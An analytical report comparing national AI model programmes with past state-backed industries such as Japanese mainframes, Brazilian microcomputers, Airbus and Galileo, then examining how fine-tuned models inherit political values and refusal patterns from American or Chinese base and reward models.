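In the 1960s IBM dominated the world market for mainframes, the large computers that banks and ministries used. Japan's trade ministry wanted a domestic industry that could compete. In 1960 it let IBM manufacture in Japan only after IBM agreed to license its patents to Japanese companies. Import quotas on computers lasted until 1975. A leasing company used low-interest state loans to buy Japanese computers and rent them out, so the makers got their money at once. In 1971 the ministry pushed six makers into three pairs and gave them roughly $200 million in subsidies over the next few years.

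One pair, Fujitsu and Hitachi, built machines that could run IBM's software. Fujitsu also bought a stake in the start-up of Gene Amdahl, formerly one of IBM's chief designers. Customers could leave IBM without rewriting their programs, and in 1979 Fujitsu overtook IBM in computer sales in Japan.

Making IBM-compatible machines left the Japanese companies dependent on IBM, and they had to follow whenever it changed its system software. In 1982 the FBI caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric trying to buy IBM's secrets. Hitachi settled by agreeing to pay IBM and to let it inspect new products for five years. Fujitsu's dispute with IBM over software went to arbitration. Under a 1988 ruling, Fujitsu's payments came to about $830 million in all, several times the ministry's subsidy to the three pairs of companies. In return, Fujitsu got the right to study IBM's software under supervision,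 for a further fee.

A Japanese bank with a Fujitsu machine still depended less on IBM than a bank that rented from IBM. IBM could not switch off the Fujitsu machine, and the bank could now choose between two suppliers. Fujitsu now bore the risk of depending on IBM, and it had lawyers and engineers to manage that risk.

The ministry's contribution is less clear. One study that Lane cites finds no positive correlation between support and growth across Japanese industries, but such a correlation can't establish what effect the support had. The success also faded as computing moved to smaller machines and American companies such as Intel and Microsoft set the new standards. Hitachi stopped making its own mainframe hardware in 2017 and turned to IBM's.

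### Brazil's protected microcomputers

Brazil's military government wanted technological autonomy in computing. From 1977 it reserved the market for small computers for Brazilian companies and shut foreign ones out almost completely. Buyers bore more of the cost than taxpayers did.

In *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (1993), Luzio and Greenstein collected newspaper prices for 513 Brazilian computer models from 1984 to 1992 and estimated how much each feature, such as memory or a hard disk, added to the price. This let them compare equivalent machines in Brazil and the United States. In 1984 an American computer cost 53 per cent as much as its Brazilian equivalent, and by 1988 it cost 79 per cent as much, though Brazil's official exchange rate distorts the comparison in some years.

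Brazilian microcomputer makers did learn, and their prices for a machine of given quality fell by about 4.6 per cent a quarter up to 1990. But American machines were also improving, and Brazil stayed three to five years behind. The published study, Luzio and Greenstein (1995), estimates that buyers lost close to 20 per cent of what they spent on domestic microcomputers. Based on the sales figures in the 1993 draft, that is a little over $400 million between 1984 and 1988. This estimate excludes the harm to other industries, such as carmakers that needed computer-controlled machine tools.

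Autonomy didn't follow either. The companies copied IBM and Apple machines, using imported chips. The government made them buy many other parts at home, where components cost two to five times the world price. They didn't export, so they sold mainly to large companies and public bodies, which couldn't easily buy anything else. Private buyers could turn to smugglers, who by some estimates supplied 65 per cent of personal computers by 1991.

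Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, promised to end the protection within about two years. Quality-adjusted prices then fell by 15 per cent a quarter. This suggests the companies could have charged less all along, though cheaper parts and exchange-rate changes may explain some of the drop. Several companies declined rapidly. Many engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign firms. In *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil*, Batista (2010) judges the electronics policy by comparing Brazil's exports with those of other emerging economies, and calls it a good example of why Brazil has a "dreadful" reputation for this kind of policy.

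The Brazilian case is the clearest of the five because it is easy to see that, without the policy, Brazilians would have bought the American machines.

### Airbus and Concorde

Airbus began in 1970 as a French and German venture, at a time when no European company could match Boeing alone. For each new model, governments lent much of the development cost. Airbus repaid them out of sales, and if a model failed it owed little or nothing. The American government put the subsidised financing at $18 billion, and in 2011 the World Trade Organization upheld a large part of its complaint. (It also ruled against American support for Boeing.)

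Airbus's first model, the A300, entered service in 1974 and hardly sold. The company received no new orders for more than a year in 1976 and 1977. It then lent four aircraft to the American airline Eastern, which liked them and ordered 23 in 1978. Since 2003, Airbus has delivered more airliners than Boeing in most years.

Concorde was developed in Europe at the same time as the Airbus A300. Britain and France paid for it, and its engineers solved harder problems. But only the two countries' national airlines bought it, and 14 aircraft entered commercial service. The governments had chosen a product that showed what their engineers could do, while Airbus asked airlines what they wanted.

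Airbus has always bought from American suppliers. General Electric engines powered the first A300, and many later models use engines that General Electric makes with a French partner. This gives the US government some control over Airbus's sales. When the United States withdrew its export licences in 2018, Airbus had delivered three of the roughly 100 aircraft Iran had ordered and could not deliver the rest.

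### Galileo

The American military controls GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The European Union approved its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002 so that Europe would not depend on a signal that another government could degrade or deny. Private companies were supposed to pay for much of it. Talks with them collapsed in 2007, largely because it is hard to sell a signal when GPS is free, and the EU took over the full cost. The system was due in 2008 and offered its first services in December 2016. By 2020 it had cost more than €10 billion.

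Galileo would have failed as a business. Its services work well and billions of phones use them, but most of those phones could have relied on free GPS instead. Galileo is valuable as a fallback. If GPS failed or the United States withdrew it, European ships, power grids and armed forces would immediately have another signal. When Galileo itself failed for nearly a week in July 2019, ordinary users barely noticed because their receivers switched to GPS. The outage embarrassed the EU, but it also showed that a failure matters little when equipment can use two systems.

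Whether Galileo was worth €10 billion as insurance against losing GPS depends on how likely a cut-off was, which nobody can measure. America has not denied GPS to Europe, and Galileo may itself make threatening to do so less useful.

Building Galileo, which was meant to give Europe independence from the United States, also required foreign help. Russian Soyuz rockets launched many of the satellites until 2022, when Russia ended the cooperation after invading Ukraine. Europe's new rocket was late, so the American company SpaceX launched four Galileo satellites in 2024. Europe had time to arrange these launches because the satellites already in orbit kept working.

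### Conditions that separate the cases

The entries in this table are judgements, and the Korean case takes up two rows because steel and memory chips differ so much.

| Case | Did foreign buyers test the product? | Did failures lose support? | Access to foreign technology | How long could funders wait? | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean heavy industry | Yes | In part | Wide | Six years of state support | Slow |
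| Korean memory chips | Yes | Little need | Licences | A decade, mostly company money | Fast |
| Japanese mainframes | In part | In part | Licences, then payments | Over a decade | Moderate |
| Brazilian microcomputers | No | No | Narrow | Over a decade | Fast |
| Airbus | Yes | Concorde did, late | Wide | Decades | Slow |
| Galileo | No | No | Moderate | Decades | Slow |

Export orders are evidence of quality that a ministry can't easily fake, because foreign customers have no patriotic reason to buy. Airbus's backers learned more from the Eastern Air Lines order than they would have from any number of Air France orders. Brazil's computer makers never faced this test. Galileo didn't either, and rightly, since its purpose was security.

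**Support withdrawn from failures.** Juhász and colleagues answer the criticism that governments can't pick winners by arguing that they don't have to, provided they can withdraw support from losers. The US government backed both Tesla and Solyndra, a solar company that collapsed, but a portfolio without any failures would have been too cautious. Competition makes failures easier to spot. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024) describes how Korea gave benefits to several companies in the same market, so that they had to compete fiercely. Korea's current AI model contest borrows this idea. But Brazil had ten main computer makers, so domestic rivalry is evidently not enough when all the rivals are protected from foreign competition.

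**Foreign technology.** The successful programmes all drew on foreign technology. Samsung licensed a chip, Fujitsu bought into an American start-up, and Airbus bought American engines. Brazil required companies to buy parts at home, which was meant to deepen the industry but instead raised the cost of every computer. The finding that memory-chip makers learned as much from foreign companies as from domestic ones also suggests that access to foreign technology helps. The payments to IBM and the lost Iranian orders show that this access gives foreign suppliers leverage, but in both cases the new producer was strong enough to withstand it.

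Airbus and Samsung would both have failed if their backers had stopped funding them after the first bad years. Brazil's government was also patient, for 13 years, but its effort failed. Patient funding helps when there is outside evidence of progress, such as a narrowing gap with the leaders or a first foreign order. Without such evidence, it only makes failure more expensive.

Some attempts worked partly because the product changed slowly enough for entrants to learn how to make it. Airlines still buy updated versions of the A320, which entered service in 1988, and steelmaking also changes slowly. An entrant can spend ten years learning and then use what it has learned for decades. Brazil's computer makers kept cutting their prices and improving their machines, but each machine they copied was out of date by the time the copy was ready.

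Samsung caught up in memory chips even though the technology was changing quickly, so rapid change doesn't rule out catching up. But each new generation of memory did the same job as the last with more capacity, and buyers could easily switch between makers. Samsung therefore knew years in advance what it had to make, and didn't need to win over customers who had built their software around a competitor's product. It did need enough money to build a new factory every few years, even if the last one had not yet paid for itself.

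Six rows can't prove that these conditions cause success, especially as they were chosen partly in hindsight. Lane adds another condition that is hard to copy, a capable civil service with political reasons to spend money well. Korea's leaders in 1973 expected an invasion and needed steel good enough for weapons. A government that mainly wants to announce a national project can let weak products survive for much longer.

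## Do national AI programmes meet the conditions of past catch-up?

Foreign technology is easier to get in AI than it was in steel or memory chips. But it is harder to tell whether a national programme is succeeding than it was in those industries, because many people use national models for free and governments pay for much of the remaining use.

### Who pays for national models

Export orders were good evidence of quality in earlier industries, but downloads of an open-weight model are much weaker evidence. Downloads are free, and a program that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds to the count in a year. Purchases by the developer's own government fall in between, since they bring in money but may reflect policy more than quality.

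Mistral, a Paris company that publishes open-weight models, has the best record of foreign sales. Its revenue rose from $20 million to more than $400 million a year within 12 months (The Decoder, *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*). About 40 per cent comes from outside Europe, including the United States (Nolan 2026, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*). That is roughly $160 million a year from customers with little reason to favour a French supplier. In April 2026 Mistral forecast earning $80 million a month by December (Deutscher 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*).

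These sales are a less clear test than an airline's order for aircraft. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment, is a customer and a large shareholder. Governments are customers too. The Decoder lists partnerships with France, Germany, Luxembourg, Greece and Estonia, and TIME (2026) reports that France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement in January. It is unclear how much of the European revenue comes from governments. Mistral also sells hosting, software tools and the work of engineers inside its customers' systems, so its revenue partly reflects how well it installs AI. Anthropic's estimated revenue, $47 billion a year, is more than 100 times Mistral's.

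Mistral is also not mainly a state project. Its first backers included the American venture capital firm Lightspeed and Google's former chief Eric Schmidt. Samsung led its latest round, worth €3 billion, and the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg took part, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

Revenue at India's Sarvam rose thirtyfold from a very low base in the year to March 2026, reaching 451 million rupees (about $5 million), according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). In the following three months, Indian consumers spent two and a half times that amount on ChatGPT, which had 330 million monthly users in India by May. Sarvam says it handles more than two million conversations a day, mostly on behalf of organisations, so the two businesses only partly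 compete.

Two of Sarvam's best-known customers are close to the Indian state. Aadhaar, the national identity system, uses Sarvam's technology for voice services in ten languages, and SBI Life is an insurer controlled by a state-owned bank. Sarvam is relying on HCLTech, an Indian technology company, for foreign sales. HCLTech invested $150 million in Sarvam and will develop models with it for clients around the world, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). Sarvam has also hired the former head of Google Cloud in India, but Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) describes building a lasting global business as the harder test.

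The Emirati institute behind Falcon has reported tens of millions of downloads, which is evidence of interest but not of sales. Naver agreed in 2025 to build a Thai-language model with a Thai cloud company, and LG supplies AI-generated share forecasts through the London Stock Exchange Group. Without revenue figures, these foreign deals are hard to compare with Mistral's sales.

### Can a government drop its champion?

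South Korea has shown that a government can withdraw support from AI developers, although it dropped the team with the best index score. France and India would find this harder because they have fewer candidates. Sarvam raised $345 million in 2026, 87 per cent of all funding for Indian start-ups that build AI for the country's languages (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*). If Sarvam's next model disappoints, the Indian government will have few other companies to turn to.

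French President Macron has made Mistral a symbol of French innovation (FrenchWeb, *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA*, 2026). Jordan Bardella, who leads the opposition National Rally, wants the state to speed up its support for the company. Because both politicians back Mistral, it would probably keep its public contracts even if it released several weak models.

That could be a mistake, but so could giving up early. Mistral released its first reasoning model in June 2025, nine months after OpenAI's, and it trailed one from DeepSeek. Its next flagship, Large 3, came out that December and was about a year and a half behind OpenAI on some benchmarks. A panel that looked only at benchmarks might have dropped the company. But Mistral's revenue was growing twentyfold around the same time, and its next large model was much better. Demand from outside customers was a useful guide to whether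 to keep backing the company, as it was for Airbus before the Eastern order.

### Foreign technology

Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and its data centres run on chips from Nvidia, which is also a shareholder in the company. Nvidia also invested $75 million in Sarvam, which has about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. Samsung had to negotiate for its first memory design, but AI start-ups such as Mistral and Sarvam can get most of the equivalent free by reading other labs' papers and studying the weights of the best open models.

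Chatham House, a London think tank, judges foreign open-source models much better for middle powers than closed ones, but warns that even open-source models may create dependence. Chips are a bigger problem. Mulani (2026), in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, describes the American and Chinese offers to other countries as "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty", meaning AI capability on terms that tie the buyer to the seller's products. Mulani advises the United States to make its version more attractive and to allow chip exports only to members of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains. If the United States followed this advice, a national programme's access to foreign technology would depend on its government's foreign policy.

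### What one training run teaches the next

Experience making one generation of memory chips seldom helped much with the next. AI developers seem to carry over more between models. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 chips and Large 4, released in October 2026, on 4,000 newer ones. Its science team has grown from three people to about 300 since the company was founded.

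According to Mistral's own figures, its Large 4 model completed 41 per cent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. This matched GLM-5.3, one of China's best open models, but was below the 60.9 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Artificial Analysis tested an earlier preview of Large 4 and put its cost per task at over four times that of comparable open models.

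The improvement came from more computing power as well as experience. Each of the newer chips does roughly twice as much work as the older ones, which helped make the cluster for Large 4 about three times as powerful. But Mistral attributes the last part of the gain, from the preview's 28 per cent on Terminal-Bench to 41 per cent, to three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours whatever worked. To use three weeks so well, a team must already have suitable practice tasks and a reliable way to grade them, and it can reuse both for the next model.

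The main training run for Large 4 used 4,000 chips for about two months, or nearly 6 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, it cost about $23 million, not far above the estimates for Motif 3 and Apertus. But Mistral has raised about $7.5 billion, and most of that pays for other things, including earlier models, experiments, staff and data centres. A government that budgets only for the final run would therefore cover a small part of what it took to produce Large 4.

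Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Nolan that the leading labs have accumulated tricks that let them train models two or three times as fast on the same hardware. He thinks Mistral can catch up, but expects frontier labs to keep the advantage of testing new ideas repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing power. If so, a programme that trains one model every two years will learn slowly, however good its researchers are.

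### Where trained researchers go

A country keeps its skills only if the people who have them stay. Chatham House notes that British research institutions nurtured London's DeepMind but that Britain couldn't keep it. Google bought the company in 2014 for around $500 million, and a steady stream of AI specialists then moved to the United States or left British universities for better-paid work.

Mistral is an example of skill moving from American companies to a French one. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, studied at French engineering schools and worked at Google DeepMind before founding Mistral in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. The American companies had in effect paid for their training. Samsung benefited in the same way from Korean engineers who had worked in the United States. A foreign lab's local office can therefore help a country catch up if people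 who leave the lab can find investors and computing power nearby.

These cases don't show how many researchers leave or return in general, which matters a great deal for a small team. If a national programme starts with 30 researchers and each year loses a fifth of those who remain, about 15 will be left after three years. Private labs can pay far more than a public institute. Chatham House thinks smaller countries can't match American pay, and points to EU plans that would try to keep researchers by offering them access to data and computing. Programmes could make their record easier to judge by publishing where their former staff work.

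### Fast change and easy switching

Samsung took ten years to lead the memory market after entering it, while Mistral took three and a half years from its founding to produce a model close to the best open ones. An AI developer has to learn at about Mistral's speed because its models are soon out of date. FrenchWeb points out that Chinese labs force everyone who publishes weights to move fast, and that openness alone no longer distinguishes Mistral.

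Unlike memory chip makers, AI developers have also had to adapt to changes in the kind of product they make. After learning to make a good chatbot, they had to teach models to reason, and then to carry out long tasks with software tools.

AI does resemble memory chips in one respect, because customers can change suppliers fairly easily. Many companies now build their systems so that they can swap one model for another, and Nolan reports that the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June sped this up. Easy switching helps a newcomer win customers but also makes them easy to lose. Mistral tries to keep its customers with multi-year contracts, which give it time to improve between models.

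### How close China's labs have come

China's open-weight labs are the one large case of catch-up within AI. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in model intelligence, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Estimates of the remaining gap vary:

- **In months.** CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. A report from Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
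- **In test scores.** Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports. The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gave about 3 per cent in October.

CAISI and China Daily each answer to a government with an interest in the result, and their figures differ in the direction that suits each government. The choice of test affects the measured gap at least as much. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5.1 by a third, and Kimi K3 did much worse than closed models in the British and American tests of cyber attacks. The gap can therefore be small on average but large on the hardest work. Four to eight months is probably a fair estimate of the gap for general use.

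### What the Chinese labs had

Chinese labs have a huge home market with little American competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. Brazil's computer makers also had a closed market and fell behind. But the Chinese labs compete with one another and publish models that anyone abroad can compare with American ones. They are also gaining foreign users. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) describes their growing popularity in the United States, where low prices are a large part of the appeal.

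Money only partly explains which countries have leading AI labs. Chatham House puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Britain had nearly half of China's total but no lab comparable to China's. The Chinese figure presumably leaves out much of what the state and large companies such as Alibaba spend on their own research, so the real gap with Britain is larger.

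China has many more trained people. Its companies train and keep a growing number of specialists, and the state pays some who studied abroad to return. Shenzhen offers AI professionals free housing, according to Chatham House.

Chips were the weak point for Chinese labs, because American export controls kept the best ones from them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, cites a White House estimate that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power. The shortage pushed Chinese labs to use less computing power, for example in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. The standard method compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens, or 5 billion for 100,000 tokens. If the model compares each token with only the 2,000 most relevant earlier ones, it needs 200 million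 comparisons, plus the computation needed to select those tokens. An analyst at Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the complexity of these calculations about tenfold.

In September the FBI and two other American agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies had bought American AI subscriptions in bulk since 2024 and trained their models on the output, gaining "capabilities worth billions". The agencies also said this had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it gave as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

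Distillation on that scale would have saved the labs a lot of work, but it doesn't explain attention that needs less compute, which is a change in model design. Both explanations are probably partly right. Chinese labs publish many of their efficient designs, so other countries can copy those freely. If the labs' progress came mostly from distillation, followers would need continued access to the best closed models, whose owners forbid distillation and can close the accounts used for it.

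### Copying China, alone or together

The entries below are judgements about a country with a few tens of millions of people.

| What China's labs had | Alone | With other countries |
|---|---|---|
| A large home market | No | Partly, if governments buy jointly |
| Many competing labs | Rarely (South Korea comes closest) | Yes, if the pool funds rivals |
| Trained researchers | Enough for one or two teams | Yes, though members compete for them |
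| Chips | Thousands | Tens of thousands |
| Published methods and open weights | Yes | Yes |
| Output from closed models | Only against the owners' terms | Only against the owners' terms |

Under the lag formula, a tenfold increase in the training budget brings a model forward by only seven months to a year. If ten countries each put $15 million into a single training run, they would gain less time from the larger run than Apertus lost through inexperience. A better reason to pool money is to keep one team working for many years, with enough computing for experiments and enough customers to learn from.

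European countries have had mixed results from pooling resources. Universities and companies from several countries built EuroLLM, which matched the much larger Apertus on an older exam. Gaia-X, a European project to build an alternative to American clouds, has had problems, and Chatham House finds that most countries still depend almost entirely on American providers. The same paper describes plans for joint doctoral schools, which would train more researchers, but most of them could still go to the member country with the best-paid jobs.

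The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) recommends that countries choose, for each layer of AI, what to build and what to get from trusted partners. According to the report, only countries already in a strong position can extend their influence by exporting AI. This makes it less likely that a small country could pay for its model with foreign sales, and gives it a reason to share a developer that already has them.

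Mistral is in practice becoming such a shared developer. It works with five European governments, one of them a shareholder, and it trained Large 4 on every official EU language. For Estonia it is still a foreign supplier. But Mistral has published the weights of Large 4, so Estonia could save a copy and keep using it if relations with France or the company broke down. That copy would not protect Estonia's access to later models, which Mistral may release under a stricter licence than the one it wrote for Large 4.

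### Where the industrial analogy fails

Anyone can download an open-weight model for almost nothing, whereas a country that wanted Korean steel in 1980 had to buy it or build a steelworks. Open-weight models greatly help latecomers, who can fine-tune them, study their design or train new models on their outputs. But they also mean that a latecomer's own model competes with free ones from the day of its release.

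Suppose a national developer spends $20 million a year on training and has ten ministries as customers, each using $2 million of computing. To cover its costs, it has to charge each ministry $4 million. A local company that runs a downloaded Chinese model has no training to pay for and can charge little more than $2 million. With 100 such customers, the national developer could charge $2.2 million, and better results in the national language might justify the difference, but few countries have that much demand at home.

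Tariffs can't keep out foreign models, because weights cross borders as ordinary internet traffic, not as goods that customs officers can stop. A government can ban foreign models from its own offices, as some do with Chinese ones, but private companies could easily evade a general ban, and obeying it would be costly. Even national developers use foreign weights when it suits their customers. Sarvam, for instance, hosts foreign open-weight models on machines in India.

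Free copying also makes it harder to earn back the cost of learning. Samsung could sell every chip it made, whereas a developer that publishes its weights can't charge for copies. Mistral instead earns money from services around its models. Selling services favours companies with a large sales force over the university teams behind models like Apertus.

The economist Tera Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, compares sovereignty to an insurance policy, whose value depends on how likely the loss is and how good the substitutes are. As long as developers in several countries publish strong models, good substitutes are plentiful and the policy is worth less. Allas notes that, unlike ordinary insurance, domestic capability can bring skills and bargaining power even if the loss never comes. On this view, a national model resembles Galileo more than Airbus. The state would fund it as a public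 service and shouldn't expect sales to cover the cost, so it would have to judge the model by the skills it builds and how well it works as a fallback.

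## Does a fine-tuned model keep the values of the foreign model it is built on?

Most national models start from weights trained by an American or Chinese company. Those weights already determine which requests a model refuses and how it tends to answer contested questions, such as whether Taiwan is a country. This section calls these tendencies "values", whether or not a model can believe anything. Fine-tuning changes some of them but has little effect on others.

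### How tuning changes the odds

For the reward-based part of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the main model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the ideal result of this process as

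π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability that the base model answers question x with y, and r is the reward for that answer. β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and Z scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(βr). For any two answers A and B, Z cancels out:

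new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(β(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the base model gives answer A nine times as often as answer B, and β = 1. The reward for B must then be ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the reward for A just to make the two answers equally likely after training.

| Extra reward for B | Odds of A over B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 2.2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
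| 4.4 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Fine-tuning usually gives no extra reward to answers on subjects that the new data doesn't cover. For example, a justice ministry that tunes a model on court judgments rewards good legal answers. If its data contains nothing about Taiwan, the tuned model tends to answer questions about Taiwan as the base model did, whichever country the base model comes from.

Fine-tuning doesn't always preserve the base model's values. The formula treats each question separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one subject can shift answers on another. Many developers fine-tune only on example answers, without rewards, or continue pretraining on text in their own language. The formula doesn't strictly apply to these methods, but they also start from the base model's odds and probably change them most on the subjects the new data covers.

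### Llama, Gemma and the word "freedom"

Developers usually make the reward model from an existing language model too, so it can bring in values of its own. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of a question asking for the best or worst thing ever in one word, and recorded how each reward model scored 263 possible answers. Psychologists had already sorted these words into two groups, "agency" for individual goals (such as *success* and *ability*) and "communion" for relationships (such as *love* and *family*).

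As answers to "the best thing", the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. This difference reversed for "the worst thing", as expected if it is real. Both families favoured communion, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly, with an average of five communion words and no agency words among their ten top-scoring words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models. Among other moral words, the Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based models to care, loyalty and sanctity.

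Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma existed before either was made into a reward model. It appeared in the finished assistants from Meta and Google, and also in the pretrained versions of a small Llama and a small Gemma. They compared every Llama 3 assistant from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 assistant, 21 pairs in all. In each pair, Llama leaned towards "freedom" and Gemma towards "love", and the gap was generally wider between larger models.

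To find out whether more data removes the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma assistant, with identical data and settings:

- With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed put.
- In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, more data meant a smaller gap. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce it substantially.
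- A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma one. Its gap with Llama remained at the largest amount of data.
- Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's method deliberately preserves part of the base model, which may explain why.

One-word answers are very different from advice to a citizen. The training runs also used small models, with only 2 to 3 billion weights, and a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Retraining all the weights might have changed the models more.

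Even so, the result suggests that a national developer could import a foreign model's values twice, once through the base model and once through the reward model. In the example above, suppose answer B should get an extra reward of 2.2 based on people's judgements, but the reward model has an inherited lean of 0.7 towards A. B then gets only 1.5 extra, so A remains twice as likely as B when the two should be equally likely.

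Llama and Gemma both come from California but have different values, so a government that wants an American base model for political reasons still has to choose between them.

### Japanese models built on Qwen

Chinese developers have less freedom than Meta or Google in what they train their models to do. Since August 2023, AI services for the public in China have had to uphold "socialist core values". Under technical requirements from February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. Developers must also keep material that China blocks, including Wikipedia, out of their training data. The rules therefore affect both pretraining and post-training, and anyone who downloads the weights may get the results of both.

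Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, looked for these effects in models that Japanese companies had adapted from Qwen. They asked 25 models, in Chinese, 300 politically sensitive questions from a test set by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. They counted refusals and evasions by searching the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "as an AI language model".

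| Group | Models tested | Average refused or evaded | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 17 | 40.7% | 0% and 67% |
| Japanese models built on Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0% and 35.7% |
| Western models (all Llama) | 4 | 5.8% | 0% and 21.3% |

The averages cover very different models. Two of the four Japanese models never refused, one refused 11 per cent of the questions and one refused 35.7 per cent. All four were built on Qwen, so the nine Qwen models in the test, which refused 54 per cent on average, are a better comparison than Chinese models in general. On average, the Japanese models refused nearly four-fifths less often than those nine, but the one that refused most did so more often than the two smallest Qwen models.

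The Western average comes almost entirely from Llama 2 13B, which refused 21.3 per cent of the questions, a higher share than three of the four Japanese models. Part of the reason is that a cautious assistant from any country might refuse some of the questions, such as one asking how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence. The refusal count therefore reflects both Chinese censorship and Meta's safety choices.

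Counting refusals misses slanted answers, which may matter more to users. Ito and Takaguchi quote two examples but don't score the rest. One Japanese model called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", and another called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. A manual check of answers from the two models that never refused suggested that much of the political slant had gone too.

Nobody knows why two models changed so much more than the others. All four had further pretraining on Japanese text, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. Ito and Takaguchi withhold the models' names, so outsiders can't check whether the companies started from pretrained models or finished assistants. The averages cover only four models from three companies, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuned models in general. Japanese users would presumably ask their questions in Japanese, which might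 produce different answers.

The study shows that a fine-tuned model can inherit the values of its foreign base model even in a country with plenty of technical skill. Some Japanese adaptations of Chinese models are registered as "domestic base models" in a government-backed project. Ito and Takaguchi think this label calls for caution.

### Uganda's Sunflower

In October 2025 Uganda launched Sunflower, a model for the country's more than 40 languages, many of which commercial products don't cover. The government worked on it with Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit. The developers' own paper, *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2026), reports that both versions of the model are built on Qwen 3 and understand most Ugandan languages at least as well as any other model.

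The China Media Project, an American non-profit research group, questioned Sunflower in Luganda, one of those languages, asking each question three times. Sunflower's answers about Taiwan's history were balanced, but it described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, avoided criticism of China's human rights record, and firmly denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator. Asked about competition from Chinese companies, a common complaint in Uganda, it mentioned only benefits, such as jobs and know-how, in two of its three answers. The third added that local businesses had been "forced to work harder".

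The China Media Project's test consists of a handful of unscored questions, some of them provocative. The project doesn't report how a Llama-based model would have answered the same questions in Luganda. Qwen is the most likely source of the slant on China, but the test doesn't prove it.

The researchers compared Sunflower with its base on one subject, the salaries of Ugandan members of parliament. The members set their own salaries, which are among the highest in the world. Answers from Qwen's models mention that this is controversial. Sunflower's answer was that the salaries reflect how hard the members work and help attract talent. That answer didn't come from Qwen, so it probably came from the Ugandan training data or the switch to Luganda. Whatever the cause, local training can replace a fairly critical answer with one that suits the local government. Many Ugandans would have no other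 assistant in their language to compare it with.

### When the foreign model is only the teacher

In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published a result that seems to contradict the Japanese and Ugandan tests. It had used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher for a new model that did not censor. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of them, while the new model said the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026).

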